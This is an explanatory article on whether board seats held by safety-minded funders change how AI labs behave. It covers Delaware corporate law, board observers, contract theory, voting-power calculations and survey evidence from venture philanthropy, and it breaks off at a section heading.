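# Board seats for safety funders as a lever on AI lab behavior

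## What a funder's board seat is, and how AI labs are governed

A board of directors is the small group with final legal authority over a company or nonprofit. A funder's board seat is a place in that group for someone a funder of the organization supplies or nominates. Venture capitalists routinely take such seats when they invest in startups, and some charitable funders have copied them. A few of those funders, worried above all about the dangers of advanced AI, have tried to use board seats to make AI labs (the organizations that build the most capable AI systems) more careful. The best-known attempt is the OpenAI board seat that came with a $30 million grant that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended in 2017.

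Whether a seat like that changes what a lab does, and for how long, depends partly on corporate law. The relevant law is mostly Delaware's, because OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations.

### What a board does

Under Delaware law, a corporation's board either manages the business itself or directs the people who manage it, and it nearly always does the latter. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the budget, and votes on large deals, some of which also need the shareholders' consent.

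The rules about who gets a board seat are often in the bylaws, the organization's internal rulebook, so whoever can amend the bylaws may be able to change who gets one. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, the shareholders of a company that has sold stock, or the voting members of a nonprofit, have the power to amend them. The founding charter can also give the board that power, without taking it away from the shareholders or members.

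Under the default rule in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can decide a question. When all seven attend, one director's vote changes the result only if the other six split evenly. A director can have more power if the charter gives them more votes than the rest, or if the board delegates much of its authority to a committee of one or two directors that includes them, though no committee may amend the bylaws.

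Boards use little of this formal power day to day. *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* (2022) is based on Holden Karnofsky's years of sitting on nonprofit boards and dealing with others as head of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky describes a typical board of three to ten people, most of them with other jobs, who meet every few months and mainly approve what the staff propose. A majority could fire the chief executive or dissolve the organization, yet members often know almost nothing about it. Karnofsky blames the combination of great power, little time, unclear responsibility and practically no accountability, but presents the account only as a personal impression.

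### Who chooses the directors

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove them without giving a reason. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms investing in startups buy preferred shares, a class of stock with extra rights, and insist on board seats to reduce their risk. A startup's charter can let one class of shares elect its own director, and then only the holders of that class can remove that director without cause. If the director leaves, the class elects a replacement. But the class can lose its seat if the startup falters and needs rescue money, because the new investors may demand that the old ones give up their preferred shares, or insist on a new board that the new investors control.

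Nonprofits have no shareholders to elect their directors. Brakman Reiser's *Dismembering Civil Society* explains that most states let the founders choose between a membership that elects the board and a board whose directors appoint their own successors. Most nonprofits have the second kind, called a self-perpetuating board. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* also describes a less familiar option, the "designator", which is a person or organization with a written right to appoint and remove one or more directors. For a funder, this amounts to a nomination right, which lets it fill the seat again whenever it falls vacant.

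Without such a right, a funder keeps its seat on a self-perpetuating board only while a particular person serves. When that person leaves, the remaining directors choose the successor and don't have to consult the funder. They can also vote the person out sooner, so a director who annoys them by dissenting risks removal.

The public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a wider brief. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit that the charter names. Otherwise ordinary company law applies, so shareholders still elect the directors unless the charter arranges something else. (The name is a trap. In California a "public benefit corporation" is a nonprofit, which may not distribute profits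 to anyone, as the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* makes clear.)

Outsiders can do little to enforce the balancing duty. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries as such. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A charity that gave a lab money but holds no shares cannot bring such a suit.

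Courts have barely tested these duties. The first Delaware decision on them came in July 2026 and is described by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A company short of capital issued convertible debt to two existing investors, one of whom had two designees on the board. Conversion would raise the investors' holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of independent directors that had negotiated the deal, alleging that it had not properly checked the market for a better one. The court dismissed the claims. Directors who sell control of a public benefit corporation must balance the three interests, whereas directors of an ordinary company must seek the best value for shareholders. The statute also protects directors who are informed and have no personal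 stake, unless no person of sound judgment would approve their decision. A safety-minded director can therefore vote for caution at the shareholders' expense with little fear of a lawsuit, but colleagues who vote the other way have the same protection.

The leading labs mix these forms. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a majority of its board is elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a public benefit corporation. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026. A funder who wants a seat has to ask which board to join and who chooses its members.

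### Directors and observers

A funder who cannot get a seat may settle for a board observer, who attends meetings and receives board papers but has no vote. Observers are common in private companies. Gasaway and Winter's *The Board Observer* cites a January 2024 survey in which 82% of venture capital funds reported using them. One likely reason is that founders have grown less willing to give up voting seats. The lead investor in a funding round may get a director, and the others get an observer or a quarterly update.

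Observers have no vote, but their limited access to information may matter as much to a safety funder. Directors of a Delaware corporation have a legal right to see nearly all of its records. An observer's access depends on their contract, which usually excludes confidential legal advice and often trade secrets. After a serious accident, a lab will want its lawyers at the board meeting, and the observer may well have to leave.

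Directors also owe the corporation a duty of loyalty, so they must serve it no matter who appointed them. Observers owe no such duty and can speak openly for the funder. The Third Circuit relied on this difference in *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals Inc* (2019), holding that two nonvoting observers did not perform functions similar to a director's and so were not liable as directors for misstatements in a share offering.

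Some lawyers see an advantage in the weaker role of observer. *The Impact Observer* (Packin and Alon-Beck, 2026) proposes someone who gets the same papers and attends the same meetings as the directors, and whose whole job is to raise the alarm about mission drift, the gradual slide away from an organization's stated purpose. In one of the paper's surveys, most of the dozen or so professionals thought such an observer would notice trouble sooner than the directors, while a few thought the role would be just for show. The respondents were self-selected and were guessing about a role that hardly exists yet, and Packin and Alon-Beck call their surveys exploratory.

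OpenAI's board has had an observer from a commercial funder. Microsoft, the company's largest backer, pushed for the position after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. It gave up the position in July 2024, saying it no longer saw a need for it. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) also reported that Microsoft had played a key part behind the scenes in Altman's return. Microsoft had no seat of any kind at the time, which suggests that a funder can influence a lab without one.

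### The funders and what their money buys

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), they have given more than $4 billion with its help, to causes from malaria to farm animals. It says it began working on AI safety in 2015. It has also begun to advise other donors, and directed over $100 million of their money in 2024.

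Wealthy individuals have also funded labs directly, at least partly for safety reasons. Elon Musk helped found and fund OpenAI and sat on its board until early 2018. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would remove a future conflict of interest, since his car company, Tesla, was doing more and more AI work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it.

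Musk donated to OpenAI, while Tallinn bought a stake in Anthropic. A grant buys no shares, and a nonprofit has none to sell. The grantmaker gets only what the grant agreement promises, and a board seat only if the recipient agrees to one. An investor usually gets shares, which carry a claim on future profits and often a vote for directors. An investor's seat can be written into the company's charter, while a grantmaker's may depend on an informal understanding and continued good relations. But an investor also gains when the lab makes money, which can conflict with a director's job of saying when the lab should slow down.

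### The case for a seat, and how to test it

In its strongest form, the argument for a funder's seat is that nobody knows in advance which of a lab's decisions will matter most for safety, and outsiders tend to hear about those decisions afterward. A director reads the board's papers, can question the staff, and may learn of a problem while it is still small. A director can also speak before a decision is made, and can persuade the chief executive to delay a release or hire a safety team without a vote. If a crisis forces the board to decide whether to keep its chief executive, the director, unlike an outside critic, has a vote.

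Open Philanthropy (2017) reasoned similarly. It found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, and thought working closely with a lab would leave it better placed to respond to whatever happened. It was also willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. By that reasoning, a seat could be a good bet even if it had no visible effect for years.

In his essay, Karnofsky judges directors mainly by whether, in a crisis, they would get the chief executive replaced if the mission required it and refrain if it did not. He also wants directors to watch for deals that shrink the board's power, such as a transfer of major assets to an affiliate the board does not control. He suggests that major funders might do this well because they care enough about the mission to have an unpleasant conversation. But the job he describes is odd, because a director goes along with management for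 years and then has to act decisively about an organization they may barely know.

A board seat changed a lab's behavior if a decision, such as a release, a budget or an appointment, would have gone differently with someone else in the seat. Attendance and good relations are not enough to show this. It is hard to establish because boards meet in private and persuasion leaves few traces, so a thin public record does not prove that a director achieved nothing. In 2017, Open Philanthropy set itself an easier test, whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities and/or changes in our thinking". A funder could pass that test by changing its own thinking, even if the lab acted exactly as it would have anyway.

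A funder's influence is durable if it survives the end of the grant, the departure of its director and an open conflict with management. These events can come years apart, and what protects the funder in one may be useless in another. After the final payment, the funder has no money left to withhold. When its director leaves, it needs a right to nominate a successor or a sympathetic board. In a conflict with the chief executive, it needs a board majority, and probably also staff and investors who will accept the majority's decision.

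The board seat required a grant, the funder's endorsement and a director's time. The grant is easier to measure than the endorsement. Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that if the money meant little to OpenAI, its real gain was the public backing of a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. A funder can also commit too little time. A director who spends a few hours a year on the job, as Karnofsky says most do, is unlikely to see anything early.

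## What law and contract theory predict

We can estimate roughly what a single board seat should be worth before looking at particular cases. Corporate law limits what the director may do for the funder, and simple arithmetic shows that one vote seldom decides anything. Economic theory offers more support for the idea. It explains why a donor might want a seat and when control over a decision should change hands.

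### The director is not the funder's delegate

The duty of loyalty means that a funder cannot count on its director to vote as the funder wishes. Richards, Layton & Finger (2020), a Delaware law firm, cites a 1987 ruling that directors owe no special duty to the class of shareholders that elected them. Honigman, another law firm, states the rule more broadly, to include directors who owe their election to a union, a creditor or a contract. Honigman does not mention donors, but a donor, like a creditor, supplies money without becoming an owner, and it is hard to see why a court would treat a donor's nominee differently.

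Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) describes three decisions from April and May 2026 in which the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, returned to the rule. In *Guilbeau v. Footprint*, the holders of a class of preferred stock had a contractual right to designate a director. They alleged that this director had joined the rest of the board in reducing, and finally abolishing, the class's special rights. They argued that the contract implicitly obliged the director to protect them. The court disagreed, reasoning that the interests of the class and the company could easily diverge and that a director bound to serve both would be in an impossible position.

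*Zync v. Porsche* shows the risk for a director who obeys the investor that appointed them. An investor had put one of its employees on a company's three-member board. According to the company, the employee refused to act on urgently needed financing without the investor's approval, and passed the investor confidential material about its competitors. The company failed to raise the money and shut down. The court allowed it to sue the director for disloyalty and the investor for aiding the breach. The company has not yet proved its claims, but a funder can face a lawsuit over its instructions to a director.

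A funder may talk to its director, and the two may agree, provided the director honestly acts for the good of the whole company. The funder may not tell the director to do something that the funder knows would harm the company. In *DSM Holdco v. Demoulas*, three outside directors on a family company's five-member board removed the chief executive. He argued that they were beholden to his sisters, who had appointed them and were in a long dispute with him. Some of the directors had consulted the sisters and taken their concerns into account, but the court upheld the removal after a trial. The directors had joined the board over several years, had no unified agenda, and had tried to work with the chief executive first.

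All three companies had shareholders, whereas a nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to the organization and its charitable purpose. The rule therefore constrains a safety funder less than a commercial investor. If a lab's stated purpose is to make AI benefit humanity, a director who argues for delaying a risky release is doing their job, no matter who put them on the board. The rule constrains the funder more when the funder wants something the lab's purpose does not require, such as a contract for another group the funder supports.

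### What the funder may hear, and who comes next

A designated director has the same right to information as the rest of the board, according to Bloomberg Law's *So You've Got a Shareholder-Nominated Director, Now What*, but faces more limits on passing it to the funder. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists* (2024) explains that Delaware directors may share confidential information with the stockholder that designated them if the stockholder has a right to designate a director, either by contract or through its voting power. They may also share it if they control the stockholder or are its fiduciary, meaning someone with a legal duty to look after its interests. Courts accept that a person with duties to both organizations cannot set aside what they learn in one role when acting in the other.

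Proposing a director does not by itself give an investor a right to the company's privileged information. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *If You Have Someone Else's Stuff, You've Gotta Give It Back* describes a case in which the investor Carl Icahn's funds claimed that right at Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, because a director was their nominee and worked for another Icahn company. The court rejected the claim because the funds had no contractual right to designate the director and the director had no fiduciary role with them.

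A nomination right therefore gives a funder a seat and also helps it find out what its director learns. A grantmaker with only an informal understanding is in a weaker position. Its own chief executive, serving as the director, could perhaps report back as its fiduciary, but an outside expert it had only suggested probably could not. Because the rule developed around stockholders, a grantmaker would be wise to have the grant agreement specify whether the director may share information with it. Even then, the director may not share information in a way that harms the lab.

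A nomination right also matters when the director leaves. Without one, a self-perpetuating board can leave the seat empty or give it to someone who knows about finance or government rather than safety, and the funder can't sue because no promise was broken. A written right secures the seat, but the person who fills it may still vote against those who put them there, as the stockholders in *Guilbeau* discovered.

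### Why donors sit on boards

A common explanation for nonprofits is "contract failure", a theory the legal scholar Henry Hansmann put forward in 1980. Someone who pays a charity to feed strangers abroad cannot easily check whether the food arrived, and so cannot easily enforce a contract to deliver it. Nonprofits partly remedy this because they are barred from distributing profits to the people who control them, so their managers gain less from cheating donors than the owners of a business would.

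*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits, and that comparing what managers of each would gain from cheating is the wrong test. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* rejects Hansmann's account of nonprofits that serve paying customers, but keeps a refined version of it for those that depend on donors.

AI safety is an extreme case of the donor's problem. A donor who pays a lab to be careful is paying to prevent accidents, and may never find out whether the money prevented any. The donor fears that the lab's leaders will move too fast, perhaps out of ambition or a sincere belief that they ought to build advanced AI first. The ban on distributing profits does little to help, because leaders can move too fast without receiving a dividend.

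Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, offer a reason for donors to join the board. They divide decision-making into four steps: proposing a decision, approving it, carrying it out, and monitoring the results. They argue that when the people in charge do not bear the financial consequences of their decisions, organizations survive by separating these roles, so that managers propose and carry out decisions while the board approves and monitors them.

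An outsider who thinks a listed company's board is failing can buy up the shares and replace the board, but nobody can take over a nonprofit this way. Donors would therefore have little protection if staff and their chosen experts filled the board. Fama and Jensen say this is why nonprofit boards contain few staff and consist mainly of substantial donors who serve without pay. Members usually have to keep giving money or time, which also reassures other donors that the board takes its job seriously.

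A funder that makes one large grant meets the condition of continued giving only while the grant lasts. After that, it can contribute only its director's time. The theory explains why donors as a group have board seats, but it does not imply that any one donor can count on keeping theirs. It is also not direct evidence that donors on boards change decisions. Fama and Jensen knew of only one donor-financed nonprofit without such a board, the Roman Catholic Church, and they reason largely that an arrangement this common has survived because it probably does some good.

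Their argument also fits a lab less well once it has customers. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) counts OpenAI among the nonprofit enterprises funded mainly by operating revenue rather than donations. As sales and investment replace donations, a lab has less reason to keep its donors on the board.

### Who should decide what nobody foresaw

No grant agreement can state what a lab must do in every situation. If one could, the funder would hardly need a board seat. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, gives the example of a 1980 contract between IBM and Microsoft, which could not realistically have covered the rise of the internet. Economists call such a contract incomplete. The parties can still agree in advance on who will decide when something unexpected happens. Normally that is the board, but if a company fails to repay its debts, its creditors can seize assets or push it into bankruptcy, where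 they often acquire some of the owners' powers.

In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) modeled an entrepreneur who has no money and needs funds from a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the entrepreneur also cares about other things. If no contract can align their aims, they have to decide who will be in control. Under some conditions, the best arrangement is for control to depend on how things turn out, as it does with ordinary debt. In a short comment with the same title, Vauhkonen (2002) showed that this result holds only if the model meets an additional condition.

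An invented example shows how the idea might apply to a safety funder. A lab is deciding whether to release a new model, and release is worth 10 to the lab regardless of the safety test results. The expected harm to the public is 2 if the tests come out clean and 40 if they find something dangerous, so the lab should release the model only after clean tests. Suppose the lab counts only its own gain, while the funder counts only the harm. The lab would then always release the model, and the funder would always block it. They reach the right decision each time only if the lab has control after clean tests and the funder has control after bad ones.

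Bargaining could also solve the problem. After bad tests, the funder could offer the lab a little more than 10 to hold the model back. That might work with a small nonprofit, but not with a lab that expects to earn billions from the release. Aghion and Bolton's model assumes the investor is richer, but a philanthropist may have less money than a leading AI lab.

A single permanent seat carries one vote whether things are going well or badly, so it does not shift control. An agreement that gives the funder extra votes or a veto after a stated event would be a closer match. Both sides would have to be able to tell whether the event had happened. A missed loan payment is easy to establish, but a lab and its funder could argue for months about whether a test result was alarming enough to count.

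### How much one vote is worth

Game theory offers a way to measure the value of a vote. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, proposed what people now call the Shapley-Shubik index. Imagine that the directors come out in favor of a proposal one at a time, in a random order. The director whose vote completes the majority is "pivotal". A director's index is the share of all possible orders in which that director is pivotal:

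index = (orders in which the director is pivotal) ÷ (all possible orders)

On a board of five that decides by majority, the third director in line is always pivotal. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, and each director comes third in 24 of them. If all five vote independently, each has an index of 24/120, or 1/5.

Now suppose the chief executive and one ally always vote together. They act as one voter with two votes, alongside the funder's director and two other independents. These four voters can line up in 24 orders. The pair is pivotal when it comes second or third, which happens in 12 orders. Each of the three independents is pivotal in 4 of the other 12, so the funder's director has an index of 4/24, or 1/6. If three of the other directors always vote together, they form a majority, so the funder's director is never pivotal and has an index of zero.

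Alliances among the other directors can also help a lone director. If the other four form two opposing pairs, neither pair can win alone, and the funder's director can give either one a majority. The director's index is then 1/3.

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, argue that the index measures a voter's expected share of a prize that the winning side divides, so an index of 1/5 does not mean that a director decides one vote in five. For influence over a decision, they prefer the Banzhaf measure, which is the probability that one voter tips the result if every other director or bloc decides by tossing a coin. On a board of five directors who vote independently, a single director tips the result when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, or 3/8.

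The table gives both measures for a board of five. It assumes that the funder's directors always vote together.

| Funder's seats | How the other directors vote | Shapley-Shubik index | Chance of tipping a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four independently | 1/5 | 3/8 |
| 1 | Two together, two independently | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 1 | Two separate pairs | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | Three together, one independently | 0 | 0 |
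| 2 | All three independently | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | Two together, one independently | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | All three together | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Any way | 1 | 1 |

A second seat raises the funder's voting-power index from 1/5 to 1/2 if the other three directors vote independently, but it adds no power if those three always vote together. A third seat gives the funder control of the board.

Management can also weaken a director without removing anyone. The lone director with an index of 1/6 faces a chief executive and one ally. If the board grows from five to seven and both new members side with the chief executive, that bloc has four votes, a majority, and the lone director's index drops to zero. Departures can have the opposite effect. If a board of nine independent directors shrinks to five, each remaining director's index rises from 1/9 to 1/5.

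Changing the voting rule may help a funder more than adding a seat. On a board of five, a lone director facing three directors who vote together has no voting power under majority rule. If certain decisions need four votes, the lone director's voting power index rises to 1/6, and if they need all five, it rises to 1/3. A funder could also ask for its own veto over those decisions. Mayer Brown notes that investors are usually better off holding a veto themselves than giving it to their director, because a director has to use it in the interests of the whole company.

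### What the arithmetic leaves out

Both measures cover only questions that come to a vote. In Fama and Jensen's account, managers make the proposals, which gives them a good deal of say over what the board considers. A lab's managers may never ask the board whether to skip a round of safety testing. Coin tosses are also a poor model of directors, who have usually heard the same presentation from the chief executive and often agree. So on most boards of five, the chance that the other four split evenly is probably far below 3/8.

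For a director's vote to change what a lab does, the question has to reach the board, the other four directors have to split evenly, the director has to vote differently from whoever would otherwise have held the seat, and the decision has to stick. Made-up probabilities of 1/2, 3/8, 1/2 and 2/3 for these steps give a 1 in 16 chance for each important decision. If an even split happens only one time in 20, the chance falls to 1 in 120. A funder might still accept that chance if the decision mattered enough. Open Philanthropy took roughly this attitude to small chances of large effects.

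A director's ability to persuade may be worth more than the director's vote. Suppose a lone director faces three allies and permanently wins one of them over. The two then form a pair with a voting power index of 1/3, the same as the two remaining allies have together.

To persuade colleagues, though, a director has to know what is happening at the lab. Fama and Jensen point out that university trustees are mostly donors rather than experts, and rely on faculty committees and outside reviewers to judge the administration's proposals. Fama and Jensen also expect corporate boards to include several senior managers, partly so that the board does not depend on one person's account. A safety funder's director who hears only from the chief executive has neither way to check what the chief executive says. A director who talks regularly with the lab's safety researchers, or who can commission an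 outside review, should be able to do much more.

A director can also threaten to resign in public. The threat is most powerful while the lab still needs the funder's reputation, so it probably weakens as the lab grows and finds other backers. Carrying it out means giving up the seat, so a director can do it only once. Confidentiality may also stop the director from telling outsiders exactly what went wrong.

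Finally, a valid board vote does not always decide the outcome. The chief executive in the *Demoulas* case had previously organized an employee walkout and a customer boycott to keep control, and seemed ready to do it again. The directors hired lawyers and public relations firms before they removed him. An AI lab's board is especially vulnerable to such pressure because skilled staff can leave for a competitor and investors can withhold money or computing power, as OpenAI's directors learned in November 2023.

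### Predictions

These arguments lead to several predictions that surveys, statistical studies and the history of AI labs could contradict:

1. Funders and grantees will credit a board seat with better information and advice much more often than with a different decision.
2. Adding one outsider to a united board will change little. Giving outsiders a majority or a veto will change much more.
3. A funder without a nomination right will usually lose its seat when its director leaves, especially if the grant has ended.
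4. A lone director will matter most on a small or divided board, including one that has shrunk because members left.
5. Directors who remove a popular chief executive will struggle to make the decision stick unless they have prepared staff and investors for it.
6. A right that the funder holds under a contract will survive a change of director better than influence that depends on one person.

The case for a lone seat would look much stronger if funders' directors had repeatedly talked united boards out of risky plans. It would also look stronger if boards had kept choosing a former funder's candidates when they didn't have to.

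## What venture philanthropists and their grantees report

Venture philanthropy is grantmaking modeled on venture capital. The funder commits money for several years, advises the grantee closely and sometimes takes a seat on its board. Venture philanthropists have sat on charities' boards for more than two decades, so their experience can test the first prediction. It holds that funders and grantees will say a board seat led to better information and advice much more often than they say it changed a decision.

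### From a manifesto to a shakeout

"Virtuous Capital", a 1997 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, urged foundations to learn from venture capitalists, and many people in the field treat it as their manifesto. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Venturing a Bet on Giving* (2000) cites figures from "Virtuous Capital" showing that, of more than 35,000 grants from 1995 in the five states with the most foundations, only 5.2% ran for more than one year.

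Dozens of new funds, often backed by technology entrepreneurs, promised a better approach. They offered long-term support and business advice in return for measurable results, and some also wanted seats on their grantees' boards. Most traditional foundations and many charities considered board seats intrusive because they might give a funder too much say over a charity's mission.

The funds were mostly young and small. *Filling the Performance Gap* (Letts and Ryan, 2003) reproduces a 2002 count of 42 funds with $400 million between them. Two-thirds had incorporated since the start of 1999. The average fund had 3.4 staff, too few to sit on many boards.

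Several of these funds ended too soon to show what their board seats achieved. Gib Myers, a venture capitalist, started the Entrepreneurs' Foundation in 1998 and joined the board of its first grantee, a school improvement group that received an initial $325,000. Myers told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a funder who stays off the board is not "really taking enough responsibility". The foundation relied on stock options donated by startups, and it lost that income when stock market listings collapsed in 2001. It gave up this kind of grantmaking after three grants, according to the Chronicle's *A Revolution Was Ventured, But What Did It Gain?* (2003). The drug company Pfizer had already closed a similar fund because it no longer fitted the company's giving. Both funders withdrew for reasons unrelated to their grantees.

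Other funds survived and grew, including New Profit and the NewSchools Venture Fund, which both kept taking board seats. Europe's pioneering funds date from 2000 to 2004, according to *A Practical Guide to Venture Philanthropy and Social Impact Investment* (2018), from the European Venture Philanthropy Association (EVPA). EVPA, now called Impact Europe, is the funders' own association and has surveyed the European funds regularly since 2011.

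### What grantees told Letts and Ryan

Christine Letts and William Ryan co-wrote the 1997 article, so they were already sympathetic to the idea. Their 2003 study covered two independent foundations, two community foundations and two corporations. They preferred to call these funders "high-engagement", partly because many charity workers found "venture" offensive. The six funders had 116 grantees. Letts and Ryan heard from 43 of them in interviews and group discussions and collected surveys from 71. The grantees' budgets ranged from $150,000 to $26 million, and the grants from $30,000 to $600,000.

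Most of these grantees found the relationship both effective and satisfying. The Chronicle later attributed this view to most of the 116, which the study can't support because many of the 116 did not take part. Most of the relationships had also lasted longer than seven years, so the group would include few charities that disliked the arrangement and left early.

Letts and Ryan concluded that the approach works through a combination of alignment, reliable money and what they call strategy coaching. Alignment means that funder and grantee want much the same result. Four of the six funders refused unsolicited proposals, because a charity applying for money has every reason to play down its differences with the funder. Reliable money lets a charity plan, and after several years of grants its director may feel safe enough to admit to a problem. Strategy coaching mostly means frequent phone calls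 and short meetings in which the funder asks hard questions and then helps pay for the answers.

Each of these is common in ordinary grantmaking, but together they give the funder power that grantees will tolerate. A charity accepts hard questions because the money is dependable, and the questions are useful because both sides want the same thing. Grantees value the funders' formal training programs only modestly.

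This power did change decisions. The director of one job training charity credited a local foundation with forcing a reorganization in which the charity dismissed four people within about a year and a half. The director thought the dismissals were overdue. Letts and Ryan do not attribute the change to a board seat. The funders they describe worked mainly through the executive director, and one of Letts and Ryan's main recommendations was that funders start talking to the board as well.

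Some grantees who were pressured without enough support misled their funders. One admitted, "We lied to them". Another group, under heavy pressure from its funder at the start, gave its program officer assurances to get some relief. This should worry a safety funder more than anything else in the study, because the funder wants a close relationship mainly to learn what is going on, and here the closeness gave grantees a reason to hide it. A lab's managers would have the same motive if a director kept asking about awkward test results. The director's legal right to see the records would help, but the managers' own staff write most of them.

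The goals of funders and grantees could also diverge over time. A manager at a charity that trained small businesses to employ disadvantaged workers said that its funder at first helped with daily problems. According to the manager, the funder later became interested in promoting such businesses everywhere, and its requests for data to use in its own research slowed the charity down.

The study offers little evidence about what happens after funding ends, because the influence that grantees described came from funders who were still paying. Letts and Ryan found no convincing exit strategy in any of the relationships, which had lasted more than seven years on average. A few funders had left because they thought the grantee was failing or because the two sides' aims had diverged.

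In a separate note, Letts and Ryan warned funders against joining grantees' boards. They feared that a funder on the board would protect its own investment and neglect the organization as a whole. They also expected other directors to defer to the funder, which would weaken the board's debate. They proposed that the funder instead meet the board at important moments, such as the first proposal or a renewal, and that each hold the other to account.

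The warning is a judgment, since Letts and Ryan did not compare grantees with and without a funder on the board. If they are right about deference, a funder's director has more power than the voting indices indicate, because colleagues who defer do not vote independently. That power would presumably shrink once the board stopped needing the funder's money.

### How often funders take seats, and what for

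*The European Venture Philanthropy Industry 2010/2011* (Hehenberger, 2012) reports the results of EVPA's first survey, which went to 65 organizations and drew 50 replies. Of those that replied, 28% took a board seat at most of the organizations they funded, 28% at a minority of them, and 28% at none. The remaining 16% fell outside these three groups.

For a 2010 doctoral thesis, *Inside the Philanthropic Venture Capital Investment Model*, Scarlata identified 74 funds, 38 in Europe and 36 in the United States, and got complete replies from 40. Most respondents were chief executives or investment directors. To monitor the organizations they backed, 42.1% used a board seat, and 37% kept a right to decide who sat on the board.

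The second figure is more relevant to durable influence, because such a right could outlast any particular director. But a funder that used the right against a grantee's wishes would put the relationship at risk.

Scarlata also asked the funds to rate four ways of monitoring on a scale from 1 to 7, and to say how often they used three of them.

| Way of monitoring | Average rating | Share calling it very important | Average times a year |
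|---|---|---|---|
| Informal meetings | 6.47 | 65.8% | 9.3 |
| Board seat (frequency is for formal meetings) | 6.16 | 52.6% | 4.4 |
| Written reports | 6.03 | 47.4% | 2.1 |
| Paying in stages | 5.03 | 27.8% | not asked |

The rating scale ran from "never used" to "always used". Fewer than half the funds reported using board seats, yet none rated them below 4, so the ratings probably measure approval more than use. The gap between the ratings for informal meetings and board seats is also small for a survey of 40 funds. The meeting frequencies are more informative. A typical fund met its grantees informally about twice as often as formally, so it probably heard most of its news outside the boardroom.

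Scarlata's interviews complicate this a little. Before the survey, Scarlata interviewed seven funds and analyzed the five interviews that could be recorded. Funders mentioned formal monitoring more often than informal, and the board seat was the formal method they mentioned most. They described the seat mainly as a way to help with strategy and finance. Only one remark, from a fund that wanted to protect its investment, described it as a means of control.

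Recent practice looks similar. France Invest's *Private capital for impact* (2025) describes a corporate impact fund whose team often has a board seat and advises entrepreneurs on matters such as governance, hiring, supply chains and fundraising. So far the first prediction holds up well, since funders who have seats say they use them to advise and seldom point to a decision that the seat changed.

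Funders also preferred trust to formal control. On another scale, where 4 meant the two mattered equally and 7 meant trust mattered much more, the average answer was 5.81, and nobody rated control above trust.

The funds' contracts appear to confirm this. Only 20% of the funds used anti-dilution clauses, which protect an investor's stake if the company later sells shares more cheaply. 17.1% used liquidation preferences, which pay the investor before other shareholders if the company is wound up, and 11.4% used vesting, under which founders earn their shares only by staying. Scarlata takes the low figures as a sign that these funders see little risk of bad behavior and act as stewards of the organizations they back.

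Many grantmakers seem to have relied on trust partly because grants gave them little else to rely on. Grants were the most popular instrument, used by 72.7% of the funds, and a grant buys no shares for anti-dilution terms to protect. Funds that bought shares were much more likely to use these terms, with a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. These funds also tended to put less weight on trust, though that link was weak.

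Funders can be less trusting about how grantees spend the money. *The State of Venture Philanthropy and Social Investment (VP/SI) in Europe* (Boiardi and Gianoncelli, 2016) reports an EVPA survey of 108 organizations. The share of funding that went to restricted areas of spending rose from 17% in 2013 to 29% in 2015, while the share for general running costs fell by 26 percentage points to 23%. Boiardi and Gianoncelli found this puzzling and suggested that funders have trouble letting go of control. They also noted that some respondents struggled to sort their spending into the categories, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

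The later surveys may be a poor guide to changes in the use of board seats. EVPA shortened the questionnaire for its survey of 2012 activity to focus on things likely to change from year to year, rather than on broader practices that change slowly. Taking board seats seems to be one of those slower-changing practices.

All these figures come from funders, who can be wrong about how grantees see them. In Hehenberger's survey, 58% of funders said that their grantees valued advice and other help more than the money, and 27% said that grantees valued the two equally. But when Letts and Ryan asked grantees why they stayed in such demanding relationships, the grantees said they stayed for the money. Scarlata, who surveyed only funders, acknowledges the same weakness and adds that respondents may have rationalized their decisions afterward.

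### Why some funders want a seat and others refuse

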